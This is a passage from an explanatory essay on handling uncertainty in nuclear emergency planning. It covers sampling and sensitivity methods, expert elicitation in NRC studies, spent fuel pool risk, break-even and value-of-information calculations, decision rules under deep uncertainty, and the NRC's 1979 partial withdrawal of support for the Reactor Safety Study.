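With 100 draws, the estimate of 31% could easily be off by 9 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 1. A model this simple can easily be run 10,000 times, but a detailed simulation of a melting core can take days to run once. Analysts therefore often use Latin hypercube sampling. For ten runs, they divide each input's range into ten equally likely slices, draw one value from each slice, and pair the values from different inputs at random. One run is then certain to have a warning time in the shortest tenth, where people are most likely to be caught, whereas ten ordinary random draws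 have a 35% chance of missing that tenth altogether.

Analysts then rank the inputs, usually by regression. They fit an equation that predicts the result from the inputs across all the runs. With the inputs on a common scale, each coefficient shows how strongly the result changes with that input. A straight-line fit can miss inputs that matter only in combination, so analysts may also estimate each input's share of the variance, which is the fraction by which the variance of the result would fall, on average, if they learned that input's true value. In the example, warning time accounts for 0.843² / (0.843² + 0.421²), or 80%, of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio between the two times.

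Officials can't make a core melt more slowly, but they can speed up the evacuation by hiring buses. Cutting the median evacuation time to 3 hours lowers the chance of finishing too late from 31% to about 15%. The ranking is therefore not a reason for them to concentrate on warning time. It is a better guide to research, but only if the spread in warning times comes from ignorance rather than from real differences between accidents, which research can't narrow.

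The assumption of independence also needs testing. An earthquake could hasten the release and block the roads, so short warnings would tend to coincide with slow evacuations. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of warning time and evacuation time, evacuation finishes too late in about 34% of cases instead of 31%. The table shows how this change and two others affect the decision.

| Assumption | Too late with a 5-hour median evacuation | Too late with a 3-hour median evacuation | Improvement in percentage points |
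|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 15% | 16 |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 34% | 19% | 15 |
| Median warning of 4 hours | 59% | 38% | 21 |
| Median warning of 16 hours | 11% | 4% | 7 |

The correlation makes the plan look worse but hardly affects the case for buses. A median warning time of 4 hours strengthens that case. The decision reverses if the median is longer than about 12.5 hours, because evacuation would then usually finish in time without the buses. It also reverses if the median is shorter than about 1.2 hours, because evacuation would then usually finish too late even with them. The officials can therefore ask reactor engineers whether the median could be outside that range. A median above that range is a serious possibility, since the releases at Fukushima began 13 hours or more after the reactors shut down.

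### Asking experts when there are no data

Officials can measure some inputs directly, such as by timing a drill, but too few reactor cores have melted for anyone to measure how often molten fuel breaks through a containment. In such cases, analysts can ask experts for probability distributions and sample from those. The NRC did this on a large scale in NUREG-1150, its study of five plants, partly because Lewis and colleagues had complained about understated uncertainty.

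The NRC's contractors used a looser process for the first draft in 1987, and reviewers criticized it so heavily that the contractors started again. For the second draft, they assembled seven panels from national laboratories, government, universities and industry. Specialists in elicitation trained the members to express their beliefs as probabilities. After hearing presentations on each issue, the members had several weeks to read, consult colleagues and do their own calculations. Each expert gave a distribution in a private interview and wrote down the reasons for it. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weight for every expert, then drew from the averages by Latin hypercube sampling.

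In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990) sent the NRC's commissioners the conclusions of nine reviewers, including Rasmussen. The reviewers thought this process was better than the usual alternative, in which individual analysts make informal judgements and do not always record them. But they also thought it was less defensible than an experiment or a well-tested calculation, and worried that different experts might not reproduce the results.

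Their best example was the steel shell around the reactor at Peach Bottom. Some panel members believed molten fuel would nearly always melt through the shell, and the others believed it very rarely would. Accidents in which it did accounted for about 90% of the calculated deaths. Suppose three experts put the probability at 95% and three put it at 5%. The average is 50%, which none of them believes. If one expert changes sides, the average moves to 35% or 65%, so the risk estimate depends on which experts the NRC invited.

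A single expert's judgement can affect the results even more. For the earthquake estimates, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked five seismologists to weight eight models of how ground shaking fades with distance. Four gave one model no weight, while the fifth, who had devised it, gave it all of his. The model therefore received a weight of 20%, and according to the reviewers this was the main reason Livermore's hazard estimates were consistently higher and more uncertain than EPRI's. The two organisations' medians were fairly close, but their means were far apart because a mean is sensitive to a few very high values.

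The lone expert may have been right, and excluding his model would have been no more rigorous than including it. But anyone using the result should see it both with and without his model.

The reviewers had other complaints. The panels contained too many people who analyse accidents and too few who had practical engineering experience or had produced the data. Some experts had to supply several thousand numbers. The analysts also asked for opinions on things that someone could have tested or calculated, such as whether pump seals would fail. For one question, the experts had considered pressure building up in a containment over hours. When the analysts later needed an answer for a rise over seconds, they extended these opinions without going back to the panel.

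The analysts did not convene a panel to weigh the rival methods for estimating operators' mistakes. If the control rods fail to go in, operators at some reactors have a few minutes to start injecting boron, which stops the chain reaction. One team put the chance that operators would fail to do this at 1 in 50 for Peach Bottom, and another put it at 1 in 10,000 for Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The reviewers found no difference between the control rooms that could explain a factor of 200. If anything, the job looked harder at Grand Gulf, where the operators had to fetch keys and the analysts assumed two people on hand instead of three. Each team had used its own method, and a range around either figure might not have covered the error from a consistently biased method.

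### Used fuel at closed plants

When a reactor shuts down permanently, its owner moves the remaining fuel into a deep pool of water. Several owners asked the NRC to exempt them from emergency planning outside the site, since a reactor with no fuel in it can't melt down. But if the pool drains, the fuel can overheat and its zirconium cladding can catch fire, with no containment around it. The NRC's *Technical Study of Spent Fuel Pool Accident Risk at Decommissioning Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) estimated how likely such a fire was and how much difference emergency planning would make.

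The staff examined nine kinds of initiating event, from fires to tornadoes. Large earthquakes mattered most, and the Livermore and EPRI estimates again disagreed. An earthquake would drain an average pool about twice in a million years by Livermore's estimates and twice in ten million years by EPRI's. Both sets relied on expert opinion and extrapolation, and the staff saw no technical reason to reject either, so they reported results for both. Counting all accidents, fuel would be uncovered 2.4 times in a million years using Livermore's estimates and about 0.6 times using EPRI's. These totals differ by a factor of four rather than ten because dropped fuel casks and other accidents added the same amount to each.

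The staff then compared these results with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per year. They expected that, if owners kept certain safety commitments, every plant east of the Rocky Mountains except H.B. Robinson in South Carolina would meet the guideline on both sets of figures. Robinson would meet it only on EPRI's. (Western plants needed their own studies.) A tenfold disagreement among seismologists therefore changed the result at only one plant. The commitments, such as water-level alarms and arrangements to bring in pumps, mattered much more. The staff estimated that the risk would be over ten times as high without them.

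#### How much ruthenium escapes, and when people leave

The staff's early calculations assumed that only 2 parts in 100,000 of the fuel's ruthenium would escape. The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, thought this was too low. Small-scale Canadian experiments had shown that hot fuel in air can release as large a share of its ruthenium as of its most volatile materials. *Risk-Informed Requirements for Decommissioning* (Eltawila, 2000) reported results that assumed all the ruthenium escaped. The table gives average results for a fire one year after shutdown, assuming the population around the Surry plant in Virginia and evacuation of 99.5% of people.

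| Ruthenium released | Start of evacuation | Early deaths | Cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 parts in 100,000 | About an hour after the release begins | 1.0 | 2,320 |
| 2 parts in 100,000 | Three hours before the release | 0.005 | 1,990 |
| All | About an hour after the release begins | 95 | 9,150 |
| All | Three hours before the release | 0.13 | 6,300 |

If people leave late, about 95 times as many die early when all the ruthenium escapes as when little does. Leaving early reduces early deaths by a factor of about 200 when little ruthenium escapes and about 700 when all of it does. An analyst who varied one input at a time from a single starting point would have missed how much the benefit of leaving early depends on the release.

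The share of people who stay behind shows this more clearly. When the analysts raised it from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, assuming all the ruthenium escaped, early deaths in the late evacuation hardly changed. In the early evacuation they rose tenfold, from 0.13 to 1.3, because almost all of those who died had stayed behind. The analysts would have missed this effect if they had tested only the late evacuation.

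#### Why fewer early deaths were not enough

A year of radioactive decay cut early deaths from 1.75 to 1.0 in the staff's original calculation, and early evacuation cut them much further. Eltawila nevertheless wrote that the NRC could not relax emergency planning because of these reductions alone. Cancer deaths and the total dose to the population had barely changed. Using the figures to justify relaxing emergency planning would also be circular, because early deaths fall so far when people leave before the release, and emergency planning helps get them out.

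The staff did eventually find that relaxing the requirements would add little risk, but for a different reason. They assumed that an earthquake strong enough to break a pool would also make more than half of the bridges and buildings within at least ten miles unsafe. Nobody could evacuate effectively, with or without a plan. That left dropped casks as the only important accident in which planning would help. The staff put their frequency at 2 in ten million per year. With a large ruthenium release and 5% of people staying behind, a late evacuation a year after shutdown would mean 77 early deaths and an early one would mean 1. The expected loss from relaxing the rules was therefore:

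0.0000002 × 76 = 0.000015 early deaths per year

This was about a fifteenth of the increase that NRC guidance would have allowed. The assumption that planning would not work after an earthquake favours relaxing the rules, although it looks pessimistic, because it removes the most frequent accident from the comparison. If planning did work after an earthquake, relaxing the rules would add another 0.00015 deaths per year using Livermore's frequency, ten times the first increase. The staff considered this case unrealistic, but tested it and found that the total would still be within the limit.

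This is a good example of testing an assumption in the direction that could overturn the result. The staff still did not consider the calculation conclusive. They could not name a decay time after which a fire was impossible at every plant, and they said the NRC would have to weigh other policy considerations before changing the requirements.

### Varying everything at once: an accident at Peach Bottom

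The Peach Bottom releases that Specter compared with Fukushima came from the NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA), a project that modelled a few severe accidents in much more detail than earlier studies. Most of its original results were single best estimates. In 2016, the NRC published an uncertainty analysis by Sandia National Laboratories of one of the accidents, in which the plant loses all outside and emergency power and the batteries eventually run down.

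Sandia's analysts varied about 40 inputs or groups of inputs together. These included features of the plant, such as how many times a valve could open before it stuck, and conditions outside it, such as how fast particles settle from the air, how soon people start to evacuate and how quickly they travel. The analysts completed 865 simulations of the accident and ranked the inputs with several kinds of regression, because any one kind can miss part of a complicated relationship.

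One of the most influential inputs was the reliability of a relief valve, and a more reliable valve could mean a larger release. The valve opens and closes hundreds of times to let steam from the reactor into a pool of water, which traps much of the radioactive material. If the valve sticks open early, the pressure falls and the steam keeps passing through the water. If it keeps working, the main steam pipe may overheat and burst, and radioactive material then escapes without passing through the pool. An analyst who tried to make every input "conservative" by assuming the worst about each component would have assumed an unreliable valve, and could have underestimated the release.

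The risk of early death stayed close to zero across the runs. If the accident happened, the average risk of a fatal cancer for someone living within ten miles was roughly 2 in 10,000, about twice the original best estimate. The high end of the range was more than ten times the low end. Most of the cancer risk came from living on lightly contaminated land afterwards, since nearly everyone would have left before the release. For this accident, planners would learn more from studying when people may return than from studying how to shorten the evacuation by an hour.

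That conclusion does not apply to accidents that develop faster. The analysts assumed a loss of power in every run and varied what followed, so none of the 865 runs included, for example, a pipe break that bypassed the containment from the start.

### Errors that sampling cannot find

A computer can draw only from what analysts have put into the model. Suppose that in one of every ten accidents at the invented plant, the only bridge out of town collapses and nobody can leave in time. The true chance of finishing too late is then 38%, rather than the model's 31%. No number of extra draws would correct the estimate, because the model doesn't include the bridge collapse.

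Analysts often know about the omissions in their studies. NUREG-1150 left out accidents during shutdown, sabotage, and most cases in which operators misread the situation and do something harmful. The reviewers in Taylor thought such mistakes might add as much risk as some of the equipment failures the analysts had studied at length. They also doubted that anyone could put a number on the quality of a plant's management, although they believed it had a decisive influence on safety.

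The staff who studied fuel pools also left out sabotage, and noted that emergency planning might reduce doses in such an attack. This omission weakens their finding that planning made little difference. They estimated that an aircraft would uncover the fuel about 3 times in a billion years, but they included only accidental crashes, not deliberate ones like those of the hijacked airliners that hit the World Trade Center and the Pentagon eleven months after the date on their study.

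Experts can also make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers, use the same computer programs and learn from the same few accidents. Suppose each of ten experts is typically off by a factor of 3 because of individual error, and all ten are off by another factor of 3 because of a shared mistake. Averaging the logarithms of their estimates shrinks the individual error to a factor of about 1.4. The shared error remains a factor of 3, and because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, the range of estimates doesn't reflect it and looks too narrow.

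People usually discover shared errors through experience. After Three Mile Island, several people independently noticed that far less radioactive material had escaped than they would have expected from the Reactor Safety Study. The NRC reassessed its release estimates as a result, and that work led to NUREG-1150. The shared error had made accidents look worse than they were, so a planner can't assume that experts who agree are always too optimistic.

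### How to recognise a sham analysis

An analyst can follow every step of the procedure without properly testing the plan, most easily by varying only inputs that are unlikely to make the plan fail. In the evacuation example, an analyst who fixes the warning time at 8 hours and varies only the evacuation time will find that people are too late in 13% of cases, instead of 31%. The analyst could still truthfully report 10,000 runs and a full uncertainty range for every input they varied. A reviewer should therefore start with the list of inputs that were held constant.

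The number of runs is poor evidence of an analysis's quality. For NUREG-1150, analysts produced thousands of estimates of how much radioactive material would escape, but they ran the detailed programs only 10 or 20 times for each plant and filled in the rest with simple equations fitted to those runs. The reviewers accepted this because tests suggested that the shortcut added little error compared with the other uncertainties. They also told readers about the shortcut. They pointed out that the ranges around the final risks covered uncertainty about the plant and the release but left out uncertainty in the model of what happened to people afterwards, which is a large omission for someone planning an evacuation.

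Other signs are easier to spot. The analysts may treat inputs as independent when one earthquake would affect them all. They may give an input a narrow range without saying where the range came from. They may rank the inputs by their effect on a quantity that nobody is using to make the decision, or call an assumption conservative without checking which option it favours.

A reviewer can ask the analysts which values of each important input would reverse their recommendation, and why they think the true value is not among them. Analysts who can't answer have probably not tested the decision, even if they ran the model many times. For the officials with the buses, the recommendation would reverse if the median warning were more than about 12.5 hours or less than about 1.2 hours.

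## Deciding how much preparedness to pay for

The officials with the buses agreed to buy them if at least 10 fewer evacuations in 100 would finish too late. This rule ignores how likely an accident is and what the buses cost. To take account of both, officials can calculate the break-even probability:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ loss the plan would avert in an accident

Suppose a plan costs $2 million a year and would avert $10 billion of harm in a severe accident. It breaks even if the annual probability of the accident is $2 million / $10 billion, or 1 in 5,000. Officials then only need to know whether the true probability is above or below that figure. If experts' estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000, the plan costs too much even at the highest estimate. If they range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, it is worth buying even at the lowest. Disagreement among the experts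 affects the decision only if some estimates are above 1 in 5,000 and others are below it.

The loss averted is usually much smaller than the total loss, because an evacuation can save people but not their land or houses. The loss averted also depends on how well the plan works. If the plan fails in half of all accidents, it averts an average of $5 billion per accident, and the break-even probability doubles to 4 in 10,000.

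US agencies use the same method for security rules, where nobody has a reliable probability of attack. Analysts have calculated the lowest probability at which a policy's benefits would exceed its costs, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis*. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) instead calculates how much a rule on the documents needed to enter the United States by land would have to reduce terrorism losses to justify its cost. A risk model built for insurers estimated the expected loss at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, so the rule would break even if it cut that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk were half as large, the rule would have to cut it by 14% to 26%. The model left out government property and casualties among people who were not at work, so the rule may have been easier to justify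 than these figures suggest.

LaTourrette and Willis stress that such an analysis shows what a rule has to achieve, not whether it will. The $10 billion in the example likewise needs supporting evidence from drills and evacuation models.

### How the error range can reverse the decision

When an estimate straddles the break-even figure, officials should compare that figure with the mean of the estimate. The plan's expected saving is the loss averted multiplied by the accident rate, averaged over all the rates they consider possible. For a lognormal estimate:

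mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The table applies this to a median of 5 in 100,000 a year, the Reactor Safety Study's figure for a core melt.

| Error factor | Mean, per 10,000 years | Expected saving per year | Worth $2 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | $0.8 million | No |
| 10 | 1.3 | $1.3 million | No |
| 20 | 2.6 | $2.6 million | Yes |
| 100 | 25 | $25 million | Yes |

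The median is the same in every row, and it is only a quarter of the break-even probability. The decision reverses at an error factor of about 15. EPRI's consultants had concluded that the study's error factor should have been 18 or 65, depending on how one reads them, and either would be enough to justify the plan if the median stayed the same. (They also thought the study's mean was too high.)

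Officials should spend more when analysts know less, because uncertainty raises the mean accident rate. The true rate can be 100 times the median but cannot be less than zero, so a wider range adds more to the mean at the top than it takes away at the bottom. But nobody has measured the top of the range. At an error factor of 100, the highest 5% of the curve accounts for 88% of the mean, and nearly a quarter of the mean comes from rates above one accident a year at a single plant, which no one believes. The $25 million therefore depends largely on the analyst's choice of curve, and officials should check it against experience before spending the money.

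### Checking the mean against experience

With a mean of 2.5 in 1,000, officials would expect about 1.3 accidents in 500 reactor-years. If there had been none, a Bayesian update would show how far they should lower the mean. They multiply their belief in each rate by the chance of an accident-free record at that rate, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The table approximates this by grouping the curve around five rates.

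| Accidents per reactor-year | Belief before | Chance of no accident in 500 reactor-years | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in a million or fewer | 34% | Almost 100% | 40% |
| 5 in 100,000 | 32% | 98% | 37% |
| 5 in 10,000 | 23% | 78% | 21% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 9% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 in 100 or more | 2% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The last row has only 2% of the belief but contributes about three-quarters of the mean, and the accident-free record eliminates it. On the full curve, the mean falls from 2.5 in 1,000 to 1.8 in 10,000, just below the break-even figure, so the plan is no longer worth buying. The original belief gave an 85% chance of no accident, so the record would not have been surprising, but it would still have cut the expected saving from $25 million to $1.8 million a year.

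The actual US record included Three Mile Island. With one accident in 500 reactor-years, the same calculation gives a mean of 1.3 in 1,000, and the plan again looks well worth its cost. However, an evacuation plan would have averted very little harm at Three Mile Island. Officials who count that accident in the frequency must also count it in the average loss averted, which would then be well under $10 billion.

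The usual worldwide count is three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. Updating an initial estimate with that record gives a mean of 1.2 to 1.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, whether the initial error factor was 10 or 100, so the original error range hardly matters with that much experience.

### When nobody agrees on a distribution

A Bayesian update helps only people who accept a common starting curve. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, reports that the most common response is sensitivity analysis. But a sensitivity analysis may show only that the best choice depends on the disputed number. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for that case.

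#### Minimax regret

Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given scenario than the best choice for that scenario would have. Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, a planner finds each option's greatest possible regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

Suppose officials are choosing between the $2 million plan and a larger one costing $12 million a year. The table gives total costs over 20 years in millions of dollars, including the harm from any accident.

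| Option | Cost with no accident | Cost with an accident | Greatest regret, two plans on the list | Greatest regret, "no plan" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 40 | 540 | 220 | 220 |
| Larger plan | 240 | 320 | 200 | 240 |
| No plan | 0 | 10,500 | – | 10,180 |

With only the two plans to compare, the rule selects the larger one. If someone adds the option of having no plan, the rule selects the basic plan instead, even though "no plan" has by far the greatest regret and so could not be selected itself. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that a firm bidding for public work could exploit this by submitting an option it does not expect anyone to choose.

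They also object that the result depends on which scenarios planners include. When a plan has two quantities to set, such as a radius and a number of buses, at most three scenarios determine the answer, however many are on the list. Planners who use the rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on a few arbitrary scenarios instead. In the example, the larger plan has a lower expected cost than the basic one only if an accident is at least 48% likely within 20 years, yet the rule selected it without anyone defending a probability that high.

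Defenders of the rule can cite the economist Jörg Stoye, who derived it from eight axioms. Two of these limit how a new option can change the choice. For example, adding an option cannot change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in every scenario, unless the planner chooses the new option itself. His derivation answers the charge that the rule is incoherent, but it does not make the reversal in the table more sensible. A more practical reply is to use whatever people agree on. Anderson and Zachary describe a version in which planners rule out some probabilities and minimise the greatest *expected* regret. If everyone accepts that an accident has at most a 10% chance in 20 years, the basic plan wins whether or not "no plan" is on the list.

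Planners can also apply minimax regret only to the part of the problem that lacks probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses 100 climate-economy models built from published components. It averages over uncertain inputs within each model and applies minimax regret only across the models.

#### Robust decision making

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out an early version of robust decision making, which starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan against a very large number of plausible futures, look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and test it again. For an evacuation plan, they might find that most failures combine a closed bridge with a release in the first three hours. Officials could then add instructions for people on the far side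 of the bridge to shelter.

The method's weakness is that it counts failures without estimating their probability. If a plan fails in 120 of 1,000 futures, the 12% partly reflects how many fast releases the analysts included. For any plan, a determined analyst could also find a future in which it fails, so the method gives officials no basis for deciding when to stop paying for improvements.

Defenders of the method can reply that it replaces a hard question with an easier one, because experts who cannot agree on a probability distribution may still agree that a closed bridge and a fast release are likely enough to matter. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. But I see no way to avoid judging how the likelihood of those failures compares with a break-even figure.

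#### Info-gap

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for cases where planners don't even know the range of possible errors in their estimates. Planners start from their best estimate and set a requirement that the outcome must meet. For each option, they work out how wrong the estimate could be before the outcome fails the requirement, and they choose the option that tolerates the largest error.

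Suppose officials can evacuate a town or tell people to shelter, and the release may come earlier than they estimate.

| Hours earlier than estimated | People dangerously exposed if evacuating | People dangerously exposed if sheltering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 4,500 |

If officials require no more than 2,000 exposures, evacuation meets that limit even if the estimate is off by up to one hour, but sheltering exceeds it even if the estimate is right. If they would accept 4,500, sheltering meets the limit with an error of up to three hours, and evacuation with an error of a little over two. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) argues that aiming for a good enough outcome is usually more reliable than aiming for the best one, because probability models are most likely to be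 wrong about rare events.

Sniedovich (2010) objects in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that the method only explores outwards from an estimate that may be a wild guess under severe uncertainty. He also considers it a simple case of maximin, an older rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Ben-Haim (2010) responds to the second point by arguing that the two rules can disagree. In the example, officials who expect an error of up to three hours would choose sheltering under maximin, because its worst case is 4,500 exposures, compared with 6,000 for evacuation. With a limit of 2,000 exposures, info-gap favours evacuation. He responds to the first point by arguing that the analysis covers larger and larger errors, with no fixed boundary. This is less convincing, because the ranking still depends on the best guess from which the analysis starts, and he accepts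 that a different guess will usually change the decision.

The $2 million plan has a break-even probability of 2 in 10,000, and the estimated probability is 5 in 100,000. By this method, a decision not to buy the plan is right unless the estimate is more than four times too low. The theory doesn't determine whether a factor of four is enough, so officials have to judge that. The margin seems thin given what reviewers found in the Reactor Safety Study.

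#### The precautionary principle

In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions of this precautionary principle call for precautions whatever they cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong versions rule out every option, because precautions have risks of their own. At Fukushima, for example, both leaving hospital patients where they were and moving them could be called reckless.

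The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle, to be applied only when people have no reliable probabilities, some options could end in an unacceptable outcome, and people have relatively little to gain by risking it. A cheap warning system easily meets these conditions, but a mass evacuation based on a rumour may not, because it can also kill people.

#### Preparations that help in every scenario

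Officials can also favour preparations that would help in many kinds of accident. This is the idea behind capability-based planning, which Paul Davis of RAND set out for the US military in 2002. Such a preparation is worth paying for if the combined probability of those accidents exceeds its break-even figure. If a warning system costs $200,000 a year and would avert $1 billion in losses in any of four kinds of accident, it breaks even when their annual probabilities add up to 2 in 10,000, an average of 5 in 100,000 each.

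The main objection is that a general capability can miss a specialised need. Sirens and buses are useful in both a chlorine leak and a core melt, but they do not keep radioactive iodine out of milk. Without probabilities, planners also have no obvious point at which to stop buying. Davis addressed this second problem by making planners choose within a budget, so that they have to compare capabilities with each other. They then have to apply a separate break-even test to specialised equipment.

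### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

An awkward consequence of the break-even formula is that a large enough claimed loss justifies a plan at any probability above zero. A $2 million plan claimed to avert a loss of $1,000 trillion breaks even at a probability of 2 in a billion a year. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger uses this reasoning to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet, promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of it is worth the money.

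Part of the answer is that the formula counts only the loss the plan would avert. A catastrophe that overwhelms every hospital and road may be a reason to invest in prevention, but it adds little to the value of a local evacuation plan. Nobody can support a figure of 2 in a billion, either. Ord and colleagues' argument implies that at that level the chance of a mistake in the calculation matters more than its result, so the calculation can't show that a plan is worth buying or that a hazard is negligible. Reasoning from such a small probability would also justify spending the money on countless other remote catastrophes, and officials can't pay for them all.

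These replies do not prove that people should ignore all very small probabilities, and philosophers still disagree about where expected-value reasoning fails. But most emergency planning does not depend on resolving that disagreement. Across all of a country's reactors, a core melt is likely enough to insure against like any ordinary risk.

### Competing hazards

A plan can be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of the money. Suppose the same $2 million a year could pay for flood warnings that would avert $1 billion in losses from a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, for an expected saving of $10 million a year. The reactor plan is the better choice if its mean accident probability is 2.5 in 1,000, because it then saves $25 million a year, but it is much worse if the mean is 1.8 in 10,000. A wide error range can therefore lead planners to spend more on the hazard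 that people understand least.

More preparation can also make a response worse. *The Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations 2019* (2020), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that an excessively large zone could put people at risk from unnecessary action and divert resources from the areas that need them most. When enlarging a zone would do more harm than good, no accident probability would justify paying for it.

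### What better information is worth

Before deciding whether to buy a plan, officials can pay for a better estimate of the accident rate. The value of information is how much the better estimate would improve their decision on average. Suppose they believe there is an 80% chance that the rate is 5 in 100,000 a year and a 20% chance that it is 5 in 10,000. The mean is 1.4 in 10,000, so without further information they would not buy the plan.

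With a perfect study, they would know which rate is right. If the lower rate were right, they would still turn the plan down, so the study would gain them nothing. If the higher rate were right, they would buy the plan and gain $5 million − $2 million = $3 million a year. The study is therefore worth up to 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000 a year. A real study is worth less, because it can be wrong.

The study would be worth nothing if both rates were on the same side of the break-even figure, however much the experts disagreed. For the lognormal estimate with a median of 5 in 100,000, perfect information would be worth about $560,000 a year at an error factor of 10, but only about $12,000 at an error factor of 3. Officials should calculate this value before commissioning another risk assessment.

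### Plans that can expand

Officials can also buy a cheap, partial preparation now and add to it if the estimate rises. The British rules on radiation emergencies take this approach. In a detailed emergency planning zone near the site, the local authority prepares actions that people can carry out within a few hours. Many sites also have an outline planning zone further out, for more severe but extremely unlikely accidents. HSE explains that planners for this outer zone work out what protective actions might be needed, where the resources would come from and how long they would take to arrive, but do not keep those resources ready.

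An outline plan can be a good bargain. In a hypothetical outer area, for example, a detailed plan would cost $3 million a year and avert $2 billion in losses, while an outline plan would cost $200,000 a year and avert $1 billion.

| Choice | Extra cost per year | Extra loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline plan instead of none | $0.2 million | $1 billion | 2 in 10,000 |
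| Detailed plan instead of none | $3 million | $2 billion | 15 in 10,000 |
| Detailed plan instead of outline plan | $2.8 million | $1 billion | 28 in 10,000 |

At a probability of 25 in 10,000, the detailed plan is worth its cost, but the outline plan is better value. Officials would miss this if they compared the detailed plan only with having no plan. The outline plan also lets them upgrade later if a new study or an accident elsewhere raises the estimate, and they will have wasted little money if the estimate falls.

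That freedom is harder to value. *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* describes methods for valuing it in flood defences, but they require subjective probabilities for both the effects of climate change and the arrival of new information. Officials who cannot agree on one probability are unlikely to agree on several. They can instead decide in advance what finding would lead them to upgrade the plan, so that they do not have to reopen the whole dispute when new evidence arrives.

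An outline plan helps only where there is time to carry it out. If a release could reach people within an hour, buses that take six hours to arrive would prevent almost no harm, and the table's $1 billion figure would be far too high. Officials therefore have to pay in advance for detailed preparation close to a plant, or go without it.

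## How regulators have decided while the estimate was disputed

Officials deciding whether to pay for a plan can agree among themselves on a break-even probability, but a regulator has to set a requirement for every plant and defend it to owners, legislators and residents, any of whom may reject the estimate behind it. In January 1979 the NRC told Congress that it no longer trusted the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk figure. Nine months later it endorsed an emergency planning zone based partly on the same study.

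### What the NRC rejected and what it kept

When the NRC published the study in October 1975, it announced that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Its chairman called the report "a soundly based and impressive work".

On 18 January 1979 the commissioners took back much of that support. Joseph Hendrie, by then the chairman, sent their policy statement to three congressional committees, including one led by Morris Udall, whose complaints had helped prompt the Lewis review. In the statement, Hendrie (1979) and the other commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, agreed that its peer review had been inadequate, and wrote that they did "not regard as reliable" its estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents.

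The commissioners supported wider use of PRA in regulation, as the Lewis reviewers had recommended, and expected staff to keep using parts of the study where the data and techniques were good enough. The same day, they sent staff instructions on which uses were still acceptable.

Staff could:

- rank accident sequences or plant features by importance, if the things compared were similar enough that poor data would not spoil the comparison
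- use the study's event probabilities to compare designs or requirements, if they explicitly considered the reviewers' criticisms
- use the study's consequence model (its calculation of the harm a release would do) for relative comparisons, on the same condition and never as the main basis of a review
- set the overall results beside other risks, if they pointed out the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below anything experience could confirm
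- estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail, if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis.

Staff could not:

- make the study's event probabilities the principal basis of any regulatory decision
- base licensing decisions about individual sites on the consequence model until someone had significantly refined it and tested its sensitivity
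- send out copies of the study without the Lewis report and the new policy statement.

These rules are stricter about absolute numbers than about relative ones, which is sensible because the reviewers had found the worst errors in the absolute numbers. The allowance for a conservative analysis is the weakest part, because an analyst has to know how an accident unfolds before calling an assumption conservative, as the relief valve at Peach Bottom later showed. In 1979 analysts often did not know this.

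The ban on making a number the "principal basis" of a decision is also hard to enforce, because someone has to judge how much the number influenced people who had several reasons for their decision. The NRC had just tried to make that judgment about its own staff.

### The survey of past uses

In October 1978 the NRC's executive director asked each office how it had used the study. Harold Denton, who ran reactor licensing, reported the results in a memo on 11 December. Stephen Lewis, a lawyer for the NRC staff (not Harold Lewis, the reviewer), included the memo in a mailing to the parties in a licensing case (Lewis 1979). Denton's staff sorted the uses into six categories.

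| How staff had used the study | Number of issues |
|---|---|
| Relied on an absolute risk figure for a specific licensing decision | 2 |
| Used absolute figures only to compare risks | 9 |
| Used its numbers to illustrate or confirm a conclusion, or to help choose between requirements | about 88 |
| Changed its numbers to reflect other data, then used them | 12 |
| Used its methods but not its numbers | 47 |
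| Other | 8 |

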